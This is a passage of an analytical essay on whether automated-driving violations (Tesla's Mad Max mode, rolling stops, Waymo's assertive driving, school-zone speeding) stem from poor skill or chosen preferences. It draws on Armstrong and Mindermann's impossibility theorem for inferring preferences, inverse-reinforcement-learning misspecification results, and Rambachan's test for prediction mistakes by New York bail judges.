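One way to get closer is to test how well the car responds to a conflict that somebody else started. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) does this, comparing Waymo's car with a model of a human driver whose eyes are on the road. Using an attentive driver for comparison removes the advantage that a machine has over drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo still has to decide how good the modelled driver should be, since changing the model's response time is much like choosing a faster or slower part of the human population. The car's caution can also affect the result if the car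 enters the conflict at a lower speed than a person would.

Skill does not determine the crash rate either, because the operator decides how to use it. The machine that reacts in half a second can keep to 30 mph and stop 13 metres shorter than the person. It could instead drive at 41 mph, so that its passengers arrive sooner, and need the same 33 metres to stop that the person needs at 30 mph. Comparing the two stopping distances would then not reveal that the machine was the better driver.

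## Speeding and assertive driving as settings chosen by owners and operators

In 2025, both owners and fleet operators made automated cars drive faster or more assertively. Tesla owners pick a speed profile from a menu. Waymo decides how its robotaxis drive and doesn't give passengers such a menu.

### The owner's choice

Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a system that steers, brakes and changes lanes while the owner watches the road and stays ready to take over. In October 2025 the company added a speed profile named "Mad Max". It has "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than HURRY", another profile, according to the release note reproduced in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*. The same update offered a more conservative profile, "Sloth". Tesla also reposted a driver's review of Mad Max, quoted by MotorBiscuit: "If you are running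 late, this is the mode for you."

Owners soon posted videos. *U.S. Auto Regulator Seeks Details on Tesla's 'Mad Max' FSD Mode*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, described clips of cars doing 85 mph on highways with a 65 mph limit and 65 mph in a 35 mph zone. People tend to post the most striking clips, so these don't show how common such speeds are.

The stopping-distance formula shows how driving at 85 mph increases the distance a car needs to stop. Suppose a person takes 1.5 seconds to react, an automated system takes 0.25 seconds, and both brake at 7 metres per second squared.

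| Driver | Speed | Metres before braking | Metres while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 65 mph | 43.6 | 60.3 | 103.9 |
| System | 65 mph | 7.3 | 60.3 | 67.6 |
| System | 85 mph | 9.5 | 103.1 | 112.6 |
| Person | 85 mph | 57.0 | 103.1 | 160.1 |

At 65 mph, the system stops in 36 metres less than the person does. At 85 mph, it needs 9 metres more than the person needs at 65, so the owner's preference for speed more than cancels the benefit of the system's greater skill. The two distances are equal when the system drives at about 81 mph. If a truck blocked the road 104 metres ahead, the person driving at 65 would stop just in time, while the system driving at 85 would hit the truck at about 25 mph. Driving at 85 instead of 65 saves the owner a little over four minutes on a 20-mile trip.

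At 85 mph, the system still stops in 47 metres less than a person driving at the same speed. FSD therefore makes an owner safer if they would have driven that fast anyway, but not if they would have kept to 65 and go faster only because the menu offers it. In both cases the speeding is a value failure by the standard of traffic law, since faster reactions would not lower the speed the owner selected.

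In late October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US auto-safety regulator, asked Tesla for information about its Mad Max driving mode. Carrier Management (2025) quoted the agency as saying that the person in the driver's seat is "fully responsible" for how the car drives and for obeying traffic law. NHTSA does not seem to have published a finding on the mode since then.

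The agency's statement settles who is responsible for the speeding, but the preference for speeding may be both Tesla's and the owner's. Tesla decided how fast the car could go in each profile, and the owner picked a profile. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation*, Musk originally described the mode as a way to push through dense, stop-and-go traffic. An owner who wanted only that and did not expect the car to go 15 mph over the limit got more speed than they had asked for.

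### Rolling stops

Tesla wrote a preference directly into the software of an older feature. From October 2020, the feature let some cars testing FSD roll through an all-way stop, an intersection where every driver must halt. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions. The owner had to have enabled the feature in the profile settings, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. The car also needed good visibility and had to detect no relevant moving cars nearby, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Every road entering the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition was not met, the car came to a full stop.

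The car was therefore able to stop, and it rolled through only when its cameras had a clear view. Better perception might even have made it roll through more often. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla recalled all 53,822 affected cars and switched the feature off with a software update, without adding any new capability.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, responded that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022), and the company knew of no collisions. The rolling stops were a value failure when judged by traffic law, but they may not have been a failure at all by a standard that counts only injuries.

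Regulators can require a fix for dangerous driving without working out whether it came from poor skill or from a preference, so a recall does not always mean that somebody chose the behaviour. In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars because its Full Self-Driving software could, among other things, drive straight on from a turn-only lane. Fortune (2023) reported that the software also didn't always follow speed limits.

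### Misread limits and the speed of traffic

A Belgian test casts doubt on Jalopnik's argument that because Tesla's cameras can read road signs, a car that speeds or runs a stop sign must be choosing to break the law. In July 2026 Johanna.be, a group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, drove about 400 km with FSD over three days. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) reported that the car broke the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches tested around Brussels, averaging 44 km/h. The screen showed that the system had recognized the 30 km/h signs, yet it often displayed a limit of 50 km/h.

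Reading a sign and applying it are separate steps, so the car may have read the sign correctly but failed to apply it. A system that took the limit to be 50 would have treated 44 as legal. Johanna.be also found that the car was cautious around pedestrians and cyclists and often yielded to them early, which would be unexpected in a system built for haste. But it tried to overtake cyclists on streets where that is illegal.

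Tesla's documents also make a preference plausible. In *Article 39*, its evidence for European approval, Tesla asks to let FSD sometimes exceed the detected speed limit to suit the surrounding traffic. Taken alone, this request puts keeping up with traffic ahead of obeying the limit. But elsewhere in the document, Tesla presents the same feature as a way to correct limits the system has got wrong.

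To support the request, Tesla examined 708 randomly chosen moments when a car in Europe was exceeding the limit its system had determined. It left out low-speed cases, and in 98 percent of the remaining 680 the car was going no faster than the median of the traffic around it. Every sample had another vehicle nearby, so the result doesn't show how FSD behaves on an empty street. It also doesn't show how often the system had the right limit, which someone could check by comparing the recordings with the posted signs. If the limit was usually wrong, the feature mainly makes up for a competence failure, but if it was usually right, the cars were speeding because other drivers were.

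The preference may have entered through the training data. Tesla describes FSD as a neural network that learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans". Good drivers often go a little over the limit, so a network could learn to do the same without any engineer setting a number. No design document would then contain a figure like the 5.6 mph in the rolling-stop recall.

At town speeds, a fast reaction makes up for more speeding than it does on a highway. With the reaction times and braking assumed above, a system driving at 44 km/h stops in about 14 metres, while a person driving at 30 km/h needs about 17. A regulator who asks only whether the car is safer than a law-abiding human could therefore accept the speeding. But at 30 km/h the system would stop in 7 metres. If a child stepped out 10 metres ahead, the system would stop in time from 30 km/h, but from 44 km/h it would hit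 the child at about 26 km/h.

In a letter dated April 30, 2026, Sweden's transport administration said that the European Union should not approve FSD unless Tesla removes its ability to ignore speed limits (Claims Journal, 2026). InsideEVs identifies the control as Speed Offset and notes that the European version of FSD already has different speed controls from the American one. Removing the control would also be a useful experiment, because any remaining speeding would need another explanation, such as misread limits or behavior learned in training.

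### The fleet operator's choice

Waymo's robotaxis used to drive very cautiously. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, describes how they let everyone else go first at stop signs. One regular rider avoided taking them into downtown San Francisco, and her Waymo once waited behind a double-parked car for several minutes. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said Waymo needed this change to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. WHRO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) also attributed the more assertive driving to a change in programming.

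The change benefits riders, the company and the drivers stuck behind its cars, but pedestrians may see it differently. One man told Bindley that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front in a crosswalk. Whether that was a failure depends on how much weight the reference standard gives to his safety and peace of mind compared with everyone else's time.

Some of the new behaviour looked illegal. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after seeing it make a U-turn where a sign prohibited it. Other people described a Waymo changing lanes without signalling and one rolling through a stop sign. Ludwick would not discuss particular incidents, but said that Waymo designs its system to respect the rules of the road and that those rules can conflict. For example, drivers should not cross a double yellow line or obstruct traffic, but a car behind a stopped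 delivery truck may be unable to obey both rules. Waymo's cars now cross the line in that situation, as a person would.

Waymo's cars cross the line because the company ranked one rule above another, a choice it has openly acknowledged. The law is unclear here, so it gives no firm standard for calling the choice a value failure. The U-turn is different because Ludwick's example doesn't explain why a car would ignore the sign. Waymo says it designs its cars to come to a full stop. If that description is complete and the report of a rolling stop is accurate, the car failed to do what Waymo wanted, which would be a competence failure.

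The general change in driving style is harder to classify, because greater skill can also make a car more assertive. Suppose a robotaxi at a four-way stop waits whenever it estimates more than a 1 percent chance that another car will pull out. Weak software estimates 5 percent every time, so the car always waits. Better software correctly estimates 0.5 percent in nine cases out of ten and 45.5 percent in the tenth, so the car goes first nine times out of ten, although its aims have not changed. If the operator instead kept the weak software and raised the threshold to 10 percent, the car would always go first.

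Both cars would look bold to a bystander, but another car would pull out in only 0.5 percent of the cases where the more skilled car went first, compared with 5 percent for the car with the raised threshold. Waymo could compare how often, before and after the change, other road users had to brake or swerve when its cars went first. A large rise would suggest that the company had accepted more risk to save time.

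### Robotaxis in school zones

In September 2026 NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records four incidents, three videos as evidence, and no crashes. The agency estimates that the petition concerns 1,000 vehicles, a mix of Model Ys and Cybercabs. In *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, Lambert (2026) suspects that this number includes cars not yet in service. NHTSA has until about January 21, 2027 to decide whether to open a formal investigation.

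Owners do not choose the speed of these cars. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) notes that the Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so NHTSA cannot say that the human behind the wheel is responsible, as it did with Mad Max. If the cars do speed because of a preference, Tesla either set that preference or let the software learn it.

Poor skill could also explain the speeding. A school-zone limit often applies only at certain hours or while a light is flashing, so a system can read the sign correctly and still be wrong about whether the limit is in force. In Tesla's European tests, FSD passed 649 of 652 school-zone trials, which suggests it can handle school zones. But a trial counted as a failure only if the safety driver took over, so the result depends partly on how much speeding those drivers tolerated. The tests also took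 place in different countries and used an earlier version of the software.

NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board have both investigated Waymo cars that failed to slow or stop fully for school buses. The first inquiry began in late 2025, around the time people were noticing the cars' more assertive driving. The timing is weak evidence that the two are connected, because a car that didn't recognize a bus's stop signal would behave the same way.

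### Evidence that would sort the cases

The table gives the most likely explanation for each behaviour and the evidence that supports it or would settle the question.

| Behaviour | Sorting | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding in Mad Max | Preference of the owner and Tesla | Whether the car slows to the limit on the same road in Sloth |
| Tesla's rolling stops | Preference of the owner and Tesla | The design conditions, and an update that ended the behaviour without adding skill |
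| FSD at 44 km/h in 30 zones | Undecided, with signs of poor skill | Whether the car slows down once the system has the correct limit |
| Waymo crossing a double yellow line | Preference of the operator | Waymo's own explanation |
| Waymo's illegal U-turn | Undecided, probably skill | Whether the car's log shows that it detected the sign |
| Waymo's assertiveness in general | Undecided, probably both | Design documents, and how often others had to brake or swerve before and after the change |
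| Tesla robotaxis in school zones | Undecided | Whether the system registered that the lower limit was in force |

NHTSA has already asked Tesla for evidence of this kind in a wider investigation opened on October 7, 2025. The *ODI Resume* (2025) covers about 2.88 million cars with FSD and lists 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the reports concern cars that ran red lights or entered the wrong lane, so the investigation does not centre on speeding. Several incidents happened at a single intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action to address the problem. A general preference for haste would cause problems at red lights everywhere, so the cluster at one intersection points to a lack of skill.

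By December the count had reached 80 reports. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Each timeline had to show which signals and signs the system perceived, whether it perceived them correctly, whether they conflicted with its map, and what it planned to do. NHTSA also asked for a list of every relevant software change, with the reason for it and its expected effect on safety.

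If a log shows that the system misread a red light as green, the violation was a competence failure. If the system detected the red light and planned to drive on, the log alone can't show whether the plan reflected poor judgment or a deliberate trade of safety for time. The design documents and the reasons for each software change would then be more informative. In March, Jain (2026) reported in *Tesla Buys Time On FSD Probe* that NHTSA had given Tesla five more weeks to review more than 8,000 potential violations.

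That same month, Electrek reported that the investigation was one of three NHTSA had open into FSD. Another concerns how well the system detects and responds to poor visibility, and NHTSA lists nine crashes in that investigation, one of them fatal. These crashes are much easier to classify as competence failures, since neither Tesla nor its customers would want a car that fails to detect what is in front of it.

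## Why behaviour alone cannot tell a mistake from a preference

A record of how a car moved often can't show whether it made a mistake or followed a preference, and a longer record may not help. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even a complete description of what someone would do in every situation is compatible with any set of preferences. The paper studies inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer what a person wants from what they do, so that a machine can pursue it. The proof also applies when the decision maker is a machine.

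### Policy, reward and planner

The proof uses three objects. The policy, π, lists what the decision maker does in each situation. The reward function, R, scores each action in each situation, and represents what the decision maker wants. The planner, p, turns wants into actions, so it takes a reward function as its input and gives a policy as its output. All of the decision maker's skill belongs to the planner, along with every bias, false belief and slip. A planner and a reward function together explain the behaviour if

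p(R) = π.

A competence failure comes from a fault in the planner p, and a value failure comes from a reward function R that differs from the reference standard, but an observer sees only the policy π.

The first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p produces π from R. The proof uses a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Since p(R) = π for every R, the behaviour rules out no reward function. Similarly, if we know only that two numbers add up to 10, the first could be anything, because the second can make up the difference.

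### One driver, three explanations

The same difficulty arises with more ordinary explanations of behaviour than a planner that ignores its input. Suppose a driver does 45 mph on an open road and 30 mph past a school, and the limit on both is 30. Let the time saved by driving at 45 be worth 1 to a driver in a hurry. Driving at 45 instead of 30 adds a 1 in 2,000 chance of a crash on the open road and a 1 in 200 chance by the school. The table shows the scores for driving at 45 under three invented explanations. Driving at 30 always scores 0.

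| Explanation | Wants and beliefs | Score for 45, open road | Score for 45, school | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | A crash costs 1,000; knows the true risks | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 5 = −4 | Higher score |
| Overconfident | A crash costs 100,000; believes the risks are a hundredth of their true size | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 5 = −4 | Higher score |
| Self-defeating | Wants to lose time and to crash; knows the true risks | −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 | −1 + 5 = 4 | Lower score |

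All three explanations predict a speed of 45 on the open road and 30 by the school. Watching the driver on other roads would not show which is right. The overconfident driver minds a crash a hundred times as much as the hurried one but thinks it a hundredth as likely, so both would choose the same speed on every road.

The three drivers would respond differently to better information and planning. The hurried driver would change nothing. The overconfident driver would discover that speeding on the open road scores −49 and slow down. The self-defeating driver, once able to choose well, would drive at 30 on the open road and 45 past the school. If the reference standard sets the penalty for a crash at 100,000, speeding on the open road is a value failure in the hurried driver and a competence failure in the overconfident one.

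### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes matters worse, and the point gave the conference version of their paper its title, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Three absurd pairs do very well by this measure:

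- An indifferent planner with zero reward. The driver wants nothing, and just does drive at 45 on the open road and 30 past the school.
- A greedy planner, which takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for exactly what the driver does and 0 for anything else. The driver wants to do precisely this and always succeeds.
- An anti-greedy planner, which takes whatever action has the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for exactly what the driver does and 0 for anything else. The driver wants to avoid precisely this and always fails.

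Any explanation has to reproduce the driver's behaviour, and these pairs need only a line or two of code beyond that. A sensible explanation also has to specify the driver's errors and their size, such as the hundredfold underestimate of risk, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be longer. Counting the program's running time as well as its length still does not favour the sensible explanation.

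This part of their case is less secure than the first theorem. Their proof that the sensible explanation is longer depends on assuming that a person's errors remain complicated to describe even once all of the person's behaviour is known. If brains work by combining wants with beliefs, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might do the same. Even then, simplicity would barely distinguish the hurried driver from the self-defeating one, since their programs differ by little more than a couple of minus signs.

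### How costly a wrong guess can be

Suppose a machine watches the driver, guesses what the driver wants, and then acts for the driver in a new environment. Its regret is how far its results fall short of the best possible, judged by what the driver really wants.

The second theorem gives a lower bound on the worst-case regret. Suppose the best and worst achievable results score 100 and 0 under the reward function with the widest gap between them. If the machine's conduct scores 70, its regret is 30. But if the driver wants the exact opposite, the best result is the one that scored 0, and the machine's regret is 70. The driver's past behaviour rules out neither reward function, and whatever the machine does, its regret is at least 50 under one of them.

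Armstrong and Mindermann call this regret "near-maximal", but the theorem guarantees only half of the maximum, and only in the worst case. A machine that assumed its driver did not want to crash would usually be right, but it could not have learned this from the driving.

Armstrong and Mindermann call an assumption normative if it favours one pair of planner and reward function over another that produces the same policy. No observation can support such an assumption, because both pairs predict the same observations. They compare this to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. In their example, a contestant at a spelling bee has to spell "normative", says "N, O, A", then swears, calls himself an idiot and blushes. Almost anyone would conclude that he wanted to spell the word correctly, but this conclusion assumes that shame and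 regret are evidence of what a person wants. A machine that applied that assumption crudely might try to minimize blushing.

### Where the missing assumptions can come from

People make such assumptions constantly, and they mostly make the same ones. The essay *Dehumanisation errors* argues that these shared assumptions form a rough "universal human theory of mind", which gives the word "error" a meaning despite the theorem: someone who departs from it has misread the other person's goals. The essay grants that people agree only roughly. Their agreement is enough to rule out the self-defeating driver, whom nobody would take seriously, but it helps less in choosing between the hurried driver and the overconfident one, because both are common.

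A researcher can also assume that the decision maker has one of a few known biases. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who simulated agents walking around a small grid of vegetarian cafés, doughnut shops and noodle shops. Each agent had one of six planners. One planner set out for somewhere else but gave in when it passed a doughnut shop. The method inferred the agents' tastes fairly well, but the list of planners included none that sought out food the agent disliked. Even with this short list, the method sometimes could not determine whether the agent chose very erratically or failed to foresee its own temptation.

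The opposite approach is to assume what people want and infer what they believe. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of methods from economics and machine learning, gives the example of professional tennis players. A server presumably wants to win the game, so the direction of each serve reveals what the server believes about the chances of winning the point. Economists have likewise found conditions under which they can test whether bail judges make mistakes. A driver's wants are harder to assume, because the dispute is about how much safety the driver would trade for time.

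Without some such restriction, the problem has too many unknowns even if everyone acts rationally on their own beliefs. By Rawat and Rust's formula, 10 numbers describe the behaviour of a decision maker who faces ten situations with two possible actions in each, but it takes 211 to describe the wants, beliefs and patience behind that behaviour. Observing a rational agent in two sufficiently different environments can determine its rewards, up to a constant. But Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on agents of limited rationality, or on whether their poor choices come from weak planning or from false beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies the same difficulty with an AI's model of the world. The AI's actions reveal only part of that model, and the paper examines which actions this partial knowledge leaves possible when conditions change.

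An observer could also ask the driver, or show the driver accident figures and watch the reaction. Both give evidence that a record of speeds lacks. If the driver slows down after seeing the figures, overconfidence becomes much more plausible. But answers and reactions are also behaviour, so the theorem covers them too. A driver may slow down to please a worried passenger and speed up again when alone. To learn anything from answers or reactions, the observer has to assume that people mostly mean what they say, and that new facts change what they believe but not what they want.

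The internal workings of a decision maker provide evidence that its policy does not. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house that only four tens could beat, but Bob is betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and be judging by the cards, which mean that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and be judging by his confidence, which suggests that he has the better hand. Inspecting her decision procedure would show which explanation is right. In the first case, she computes her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the second, she computes it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half.

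This is why the data NHTSA requested on what Tesla's software perceived and planned could reveal more than any number of videos. But the data is useful only if the quantities inside the system represent what they seem to. Programmers label the variables in hand-written code, whereas a neural network that learned to drive from examples may contain nothing labelled "risk" or "hurry".

### Working with a slightly wrong model of people

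In practice, researchers pick a model of how people turn wants into actions and accept that it is wrong. One common model, noisy rationality, assumes that people choose better options more often but not always. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how far a person may depart from this and other standard models before the inferred wants become faulty. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) assumes that every model of human behaviour will contain some error.

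Suppose an observer assumes that the speeding driver knows the risks. Because the driver speeds when the risk of a crash is 1 in 2,000 and slows when it is 1 in 200, the observer infers that the driver considers a crash between 200 and 2,000 times as bad as losing the time saved by speeding. If the driver believes the risks are half their true size, the range should be 400 to 4,000, so the observer's estimate is too low by a factor of two. If the driver believes they are a hundredth of their true size, the estimate is too low by a factor of a hundred.

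Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) showed in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that the damage does not always stay in proportion to the error in the observer's model of the person. Where actions vary continuously, as in steering, an arbitrarily small difference between the person and the model can lead the observer to a badly wrong reward function, with a squared error more than half the largest possible value. Their proof, however, required inventing a person who differs from the model on exactly the actions the observer happens to see.

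They also proved a reassuring result for cases where raising the value of an option never makes a person switch to its rival. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla, for instance, should not switch to vanilla because chocolate got better. Under a precise version of this condition, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the average gap between the model and the person. Small errors in the model also did little harm in their tests, which used simple grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, with data from both simulated and real people.

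This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Hong and colleagues assume that the right model of the person would identify a single reward function. They show that a nearly correct account of human error is good enough, but we would still need to get one. They cite Rohin Shah and colleagues, who tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. However, Lawrence Chan and colleagues found that an observer who knows how a person is irrational can sometimes learn more from that person than from a perfect decision maker.

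### What imitation copies

Christiano reached a similar conclusion less formally. He imagined using a computer with unlimited computing power, and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations, to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He called this the "easy goal inference problem" and considered it wide open. More data normally improves an AI system by making its predictions more accurate, but here the predictions are already perfect. Perfect predictions only allow a machine to mimic the person. Doing better than the person requires identifying which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, so Christiano considered the model of error "the main affair."

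Christiano thought the approach could work in narrow domains such as driving, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. This is plausible for working out where a driver wants to go, but less so for working out how much risk the driver will accept to get there sooner, as the example of the hurried and overconfident drivers shows.

Suppose a company trains a car on the speeding driver's record. A car that imitates the record does 45 on the open road and 30 past the school, whether the driver was hurried or overconfident, so it copies the driver's errors along with the driver's aims. If the car instead knows the true risks and pursues what it infers the driver wants, its speed depends on what its designers assume about the same record. It drives just as the imitating car does if they assume the driver was hurried, but keeps to 30 on both roads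 if they assume the driver was overconfident.

Designers can also state some of the aims themselves. Rawat and Rust report that a driving system trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, had 38 percent fewer safety failures than one trained by imitation alone. But someone has to decide which results to reward, and they can leave out things that human drivers care about but don't mention. In another experiment they describe, racing systems rewarded for fast laps matched human speeds but handled the car quite differently from people.

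Even a company that relies on imitation, as Tesla does, makes some of these decisions when it chooses which drivers to imitate. Leaving out reckless drivers removes both their errors and their aims from the data, without anyone having to tell the two apart. But speeding that is common among good drivers stays in the data, whether they are in a hurry or have misjudged the danger.

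## New York bail judges and the test for prediction mistakes

Under state rules, New York's bail judges were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court when deciding whether to hold them before trial. Researchers can therefore compare the judges' decisions with a legal standard, whereas it is hard to say how drivers should weigh safety against time. Researchers can also partly check the judges' predictions. That makes bail a good place to test whether people decide badly because they mispredict or because they have a different goal from the one the law sets.

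In New York City, a defendant in custody goes before a judge within 24 hours of arrest. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, release them with non-monetary conditions, set bail, or detain them until trial (ideas42, 2021). Most studies reduce these options to release or detain, and count defendants who cannot pay their bail as detained. The judge can then err by detaining someone who would have come back (a false alarm) or by releasing someone who doesn't come back (a miss).

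### The outcomes nobody sees

Nobody can count the false alarms, meaning jailed defendants who would have returned to court, because a defendant in jail has no chance to miss court. This is called the selective labels problem, in which an outcome is seen only for cases decided one way. The economist Ashesh Rambachan studied 569,256 New York cases from 2008 to 2013, in which judges released 72 percent of defendants. Of those released, 15 percent missed court. If judges had released everyone, the share missing court would have been between 11 percent, if all 158,862 detained defendants had returned, and 39 percent, if none had.

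Researchers cannot safely assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones. Among the detained, 79 percent had missed court before, compared with 41 percent of the released. Researchers can adjust for that difference, but not for what the judge saw in the courtroom and nobody wrote down. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the judge's decision also affects the outcomes researchers do see, because a defendant who has paid bail has a financial reason to return.

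In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), the best-known attempt to get around selective labels, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on the records of released defendants in New York and asked whether it would have chosen better than the judges. They relied on how the city's courts assign cases. Judges rotate through shifts by calendar, and lawyers have little influence over who hears a case, so lenient and strict judges who work the same kind of shift see much the same mix of defendants.

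Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 15 of the 90 miss court. Strict judges release 80, and 12 of those miss court. A researcher can start with the 90 defendants the lenient judges released, whose outcomes are all known, and let the algorithm choose 10 more to detain. If 6 of those 10 missed court, the remaining 80 include 9 who did, compared with 12 among the strict judges' 80. The algorithm would then detain as many people as the strict judges, but a quarter fewer defendants would miss court.

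This comparison works only for an algorithm that detains more people than the lenient judges did. It gives no information about defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained. For them, according to the review *Man and machine* (2026), Kleinberg and colleagues simulated results under several assumptions about how much the judges' unrecorded information mattered. In one simulation the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent with no change in the number jailed, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. ("Crime" here is mainly shorthand for missing court.)

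### Aims the algorithm was never given

Gains of that size don't necessarily show that judges predict badly. A judge who releases a risky defendant may know the risk and have another reason, such as children at home with nobody else to look after them. An algorithm that predicts only missed court dates would count the release as an error. Kleinberg and colleagues use the term omitted payoffs bias for this problem, in which judges may have goals that the algorithm wasn't given.

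Kleinberg and colleagues checked the two aims they thought most likely, that judges might care especially about violent crime or about racial inequity. They found that the algorithm's choices reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and that it could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities, so neither aim explains the judges' choices. The checks cannot rule out an aim that the researchers did not think of or that court records do not capture, such as concern for a defendant's children.

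The comparison also pools the judges. Rambachan's 2022 draft of *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* points out that pooling assumes all judges weigh the two errors alike, apply the same weights to every defendant, and have equally good private information. If one judge minds missed court dates more than another, or reads defendants better in person, the difference can look like poor prediction in the pooled comparison.

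### When a mistake becomes visible

The published version of Rambachan (2024) tests judges one at a time and allows their aims to differ. In the model, a judge sees the recorded facts about a defendant and some private information, estimates the risk that the defendant will miss a court date, and detains the defendant if that risk is above a threshold. The threshold depends on how bad the judge considers each type of error. A judge makes a "systematic prediction mistake" if the decisions could not have come from accurate beliefs, whatever the judge's aims and private information.

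Without further assumptions, no judge could fail such a test. If every recorded characteristic may affect the judge's aims, each type of defendant can have its own threshold, and some set of thresholds will fit almost any decisions. If the missing outcomes may take any value, the judge may have had perfect foresight and detained only people who would have fled. Both problems are practical forms of the impossibility theorem for preferences.

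Rambachan restores the test with two assumptions. One is an exclusion restriction, under which some characteristics affect the judge's estimate of risk but not how much the judge minds each error. For example, a history of missed court dates makes a defendant riskier, but arguably doesn't make a needless month in jail less bad. The other limits how risky the detained defendants could have been, based on the outcomes of defendants whom more lenient judges released.

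A hypothetical judge sees 200 defendants of the same race and age, half with long records of missed court dates and half with short ones. The judge releases 60 of the 100 with long records, and 24 of those 60 (40 percent) miss court. The judge also releases 80 of the 100 with short records, of whom 4 miss court, and detains the other 20.

How many of those 20 would have missed court? A lenient colleague with the same mix of defendants releases 96 of 100 with short records, and 6 miss court. Even if all 4 whom the colleague detained would also have done so, the total is at most 10 in 100. The first judge's released defendants account for 4 of these, which leaves at most 6 among the 20 detained, or 30 percent. In general, the highest possible rate among a judge's detained defendants is

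(d_L + m_L − m_J) / d_J,

where d is the share of a group that a judge detains, m is the share that the judge releases and that then misses court, L is the lenient colleague and J is the judge under test. Here it is (4 + 6 − 4) / 20.

The judge has released people with a 40 percent risk while detaining people with a risk of 30 percent or less, which Rambachan calls a misranking. A judge with accurate beliefs would need a threshold of at least 40 percent to release the group with long records and a threshold of 30 percent or less to detain the 20 with short records, so no single threshold fits both decisions. Private information would not change this, because accurate estimates for the 60 released defendants would still have to average 40 percent. If the judge had released the 20 and detained 20 of the 60 at random, this would have prevented about 8 missed court dates and added at most 6.

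If either assumption is dropped, the judge's decisions no longer show a prediction mistake. If past records may affect the judge's aims, the judge could accept a 40 percent risk from people with long records but not a 30 percent risk from people with short ones. That preference would be strange, but it is possible. Without the lenient colleague, we could not rule out that all 20 detained defendants would have missed court if released.

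The exclusion restriction is the more limiting assumption, because failing the test shows only that the judge either mispredicted or had a preference that the restriction rules out. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) explains how a judge could fail without mispredicting. The court data do not record family circumstances, but a judge may learn of them at the hearing and care about them. A single parent may find it harder to get to court and also suffer more from detention. A judge who knowingly releases such parents despite their high risk may appear to misrank defendants. The problem arises only when the same unrecorded fact raises both the defendant's risk and the harm of detention, or lowers both.

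### The 25 busiest judges

Rambachan applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases, at least 5,000 each and 243,118 of the 569,256 in total. The average combination of defendant characteristics in the records has about four cases, too few to compare rates. Rambachan therefore trained a predictor on defendants whom other judges had released and used it to sort each judge's cases into ten bands of risk. Given one defendant who misses court and one who doesn't, the predictor ranks the first as riskier 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A misranking appears when released defendants in a high band miss court more often than detained defendants in a low band possibly could have.

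The table shows how many of the 25 judges failed, depending on which characteristics Rambachan allowed to affect their aims.

| What may affect the judge's aims | Failed before correction | Failed after correction |
|---|---|---|
| No characteristics | 12 (48%) | 6 (24%) |
| Race | 12 (48%) | 6 (24%) |
| Race and age | 12 (48%) | 5 (20%) |
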